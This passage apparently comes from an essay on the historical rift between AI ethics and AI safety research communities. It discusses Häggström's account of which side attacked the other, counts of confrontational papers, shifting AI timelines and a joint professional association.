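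Part of the paper can't be checked because Bristow and colleagues withheld several references to protect individuals. These include some of the sources for the charge that safety supporters had brushed aside fairness researchers' expertise. The paper does cite one useful source from before the disputes. In July 2019 David Brock wrote in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* about "wishful worries", problems that it would be nice to have compared with "the actual agonies of the present". The charge of distraction therefore already had a name more than a year before Gebru left Google.

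### Häggström on who attacked whom

Häggström says his "true heart" is on the safety side. He had expected to find both communities accusing each other of taking up too much attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. He lists few exceptions, including a "snide remark" that Yudkowsky posted in December 2020.

The public record before 2020 also shows more hostility from the ethics side than from the safety side. Later papers show the same pattern. Among papers that mention the other field, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 5.5 per cent of ethics papers as confrontational, against 0.9 per cent of safety papers. But more than nine in ten ethics papers that mentioned safety did not set out to discredit it, so "despise each other" describes the research literature poorly.

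The number of complaints from each side doesn't show which was at fault, since safety supporters could do harm just by overlooking fairness research. Häggström also relied partly on conversations with safety researchers, who may not notice their own side's slights. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* jokes that safety people want to be friends with both the ethicists and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, but that account also comes from a safety researcher.

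Häggström describes the hostility better than he explains it. He thinks ethicists rarely give good arguments against existential risk, so he looks for psychological causes. He suggests that people who kept joking about *The Terminator* may have persuaded themselves, and that someone used to seeing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that kills everyone equally. Häggström calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and it doesn't fit the period before 2020 well. In 2017, for example, Calo gave an argument against the paperclip scenario, though it may not convince a safety researcher.

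Häggström also shows how later events can distort memories of how distant a breakthrough in AI once seemed. He wants people to stop calling AI safety "long-term", because by 2024 many experts expected a critical breakthrough within ten years. He notes that as late as 2020 and 2021, such estimates were usually in decades, and the most ambitious one had a median of about 30 years. The label therefore seemed much more natural in 2016 than in 2024, and someone who now finds it absurd could easily underestimate how much it once discouraged people from reading each other's work.

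### A joint association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI puts both fields in its name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite its recent launch as a sign that efforts to bridge the fields were under way, and Roytburg and Miller address their findings to its members. Its existence shows that some people on both sides wanted a shared professional organisation even after the fights of 2020 to 2023, and that the fields' different origins did not rule one out.

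The joint association is much weaker evidence about what kept the two communities apart before 2020. By the time it began, both were studying the same language models, which they had not been doing in 2016, and governments wanted advice on all of the models' risks at once. People who would have ignored a joint association in 2016 might therefore have joined one a decade later, even if the earlier obstacles were real.

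The AIES conference had been open to both communities since 2018, and most researchers still worked with their own side, so the new association also does not show that the communities had only lacked somewhere to meet. Papers written together by members who would not otherwise have met would be better evidence that a shared institution makes a difference. The two large studies of published papers stop in 2025, which is too early to show whether this is happening.
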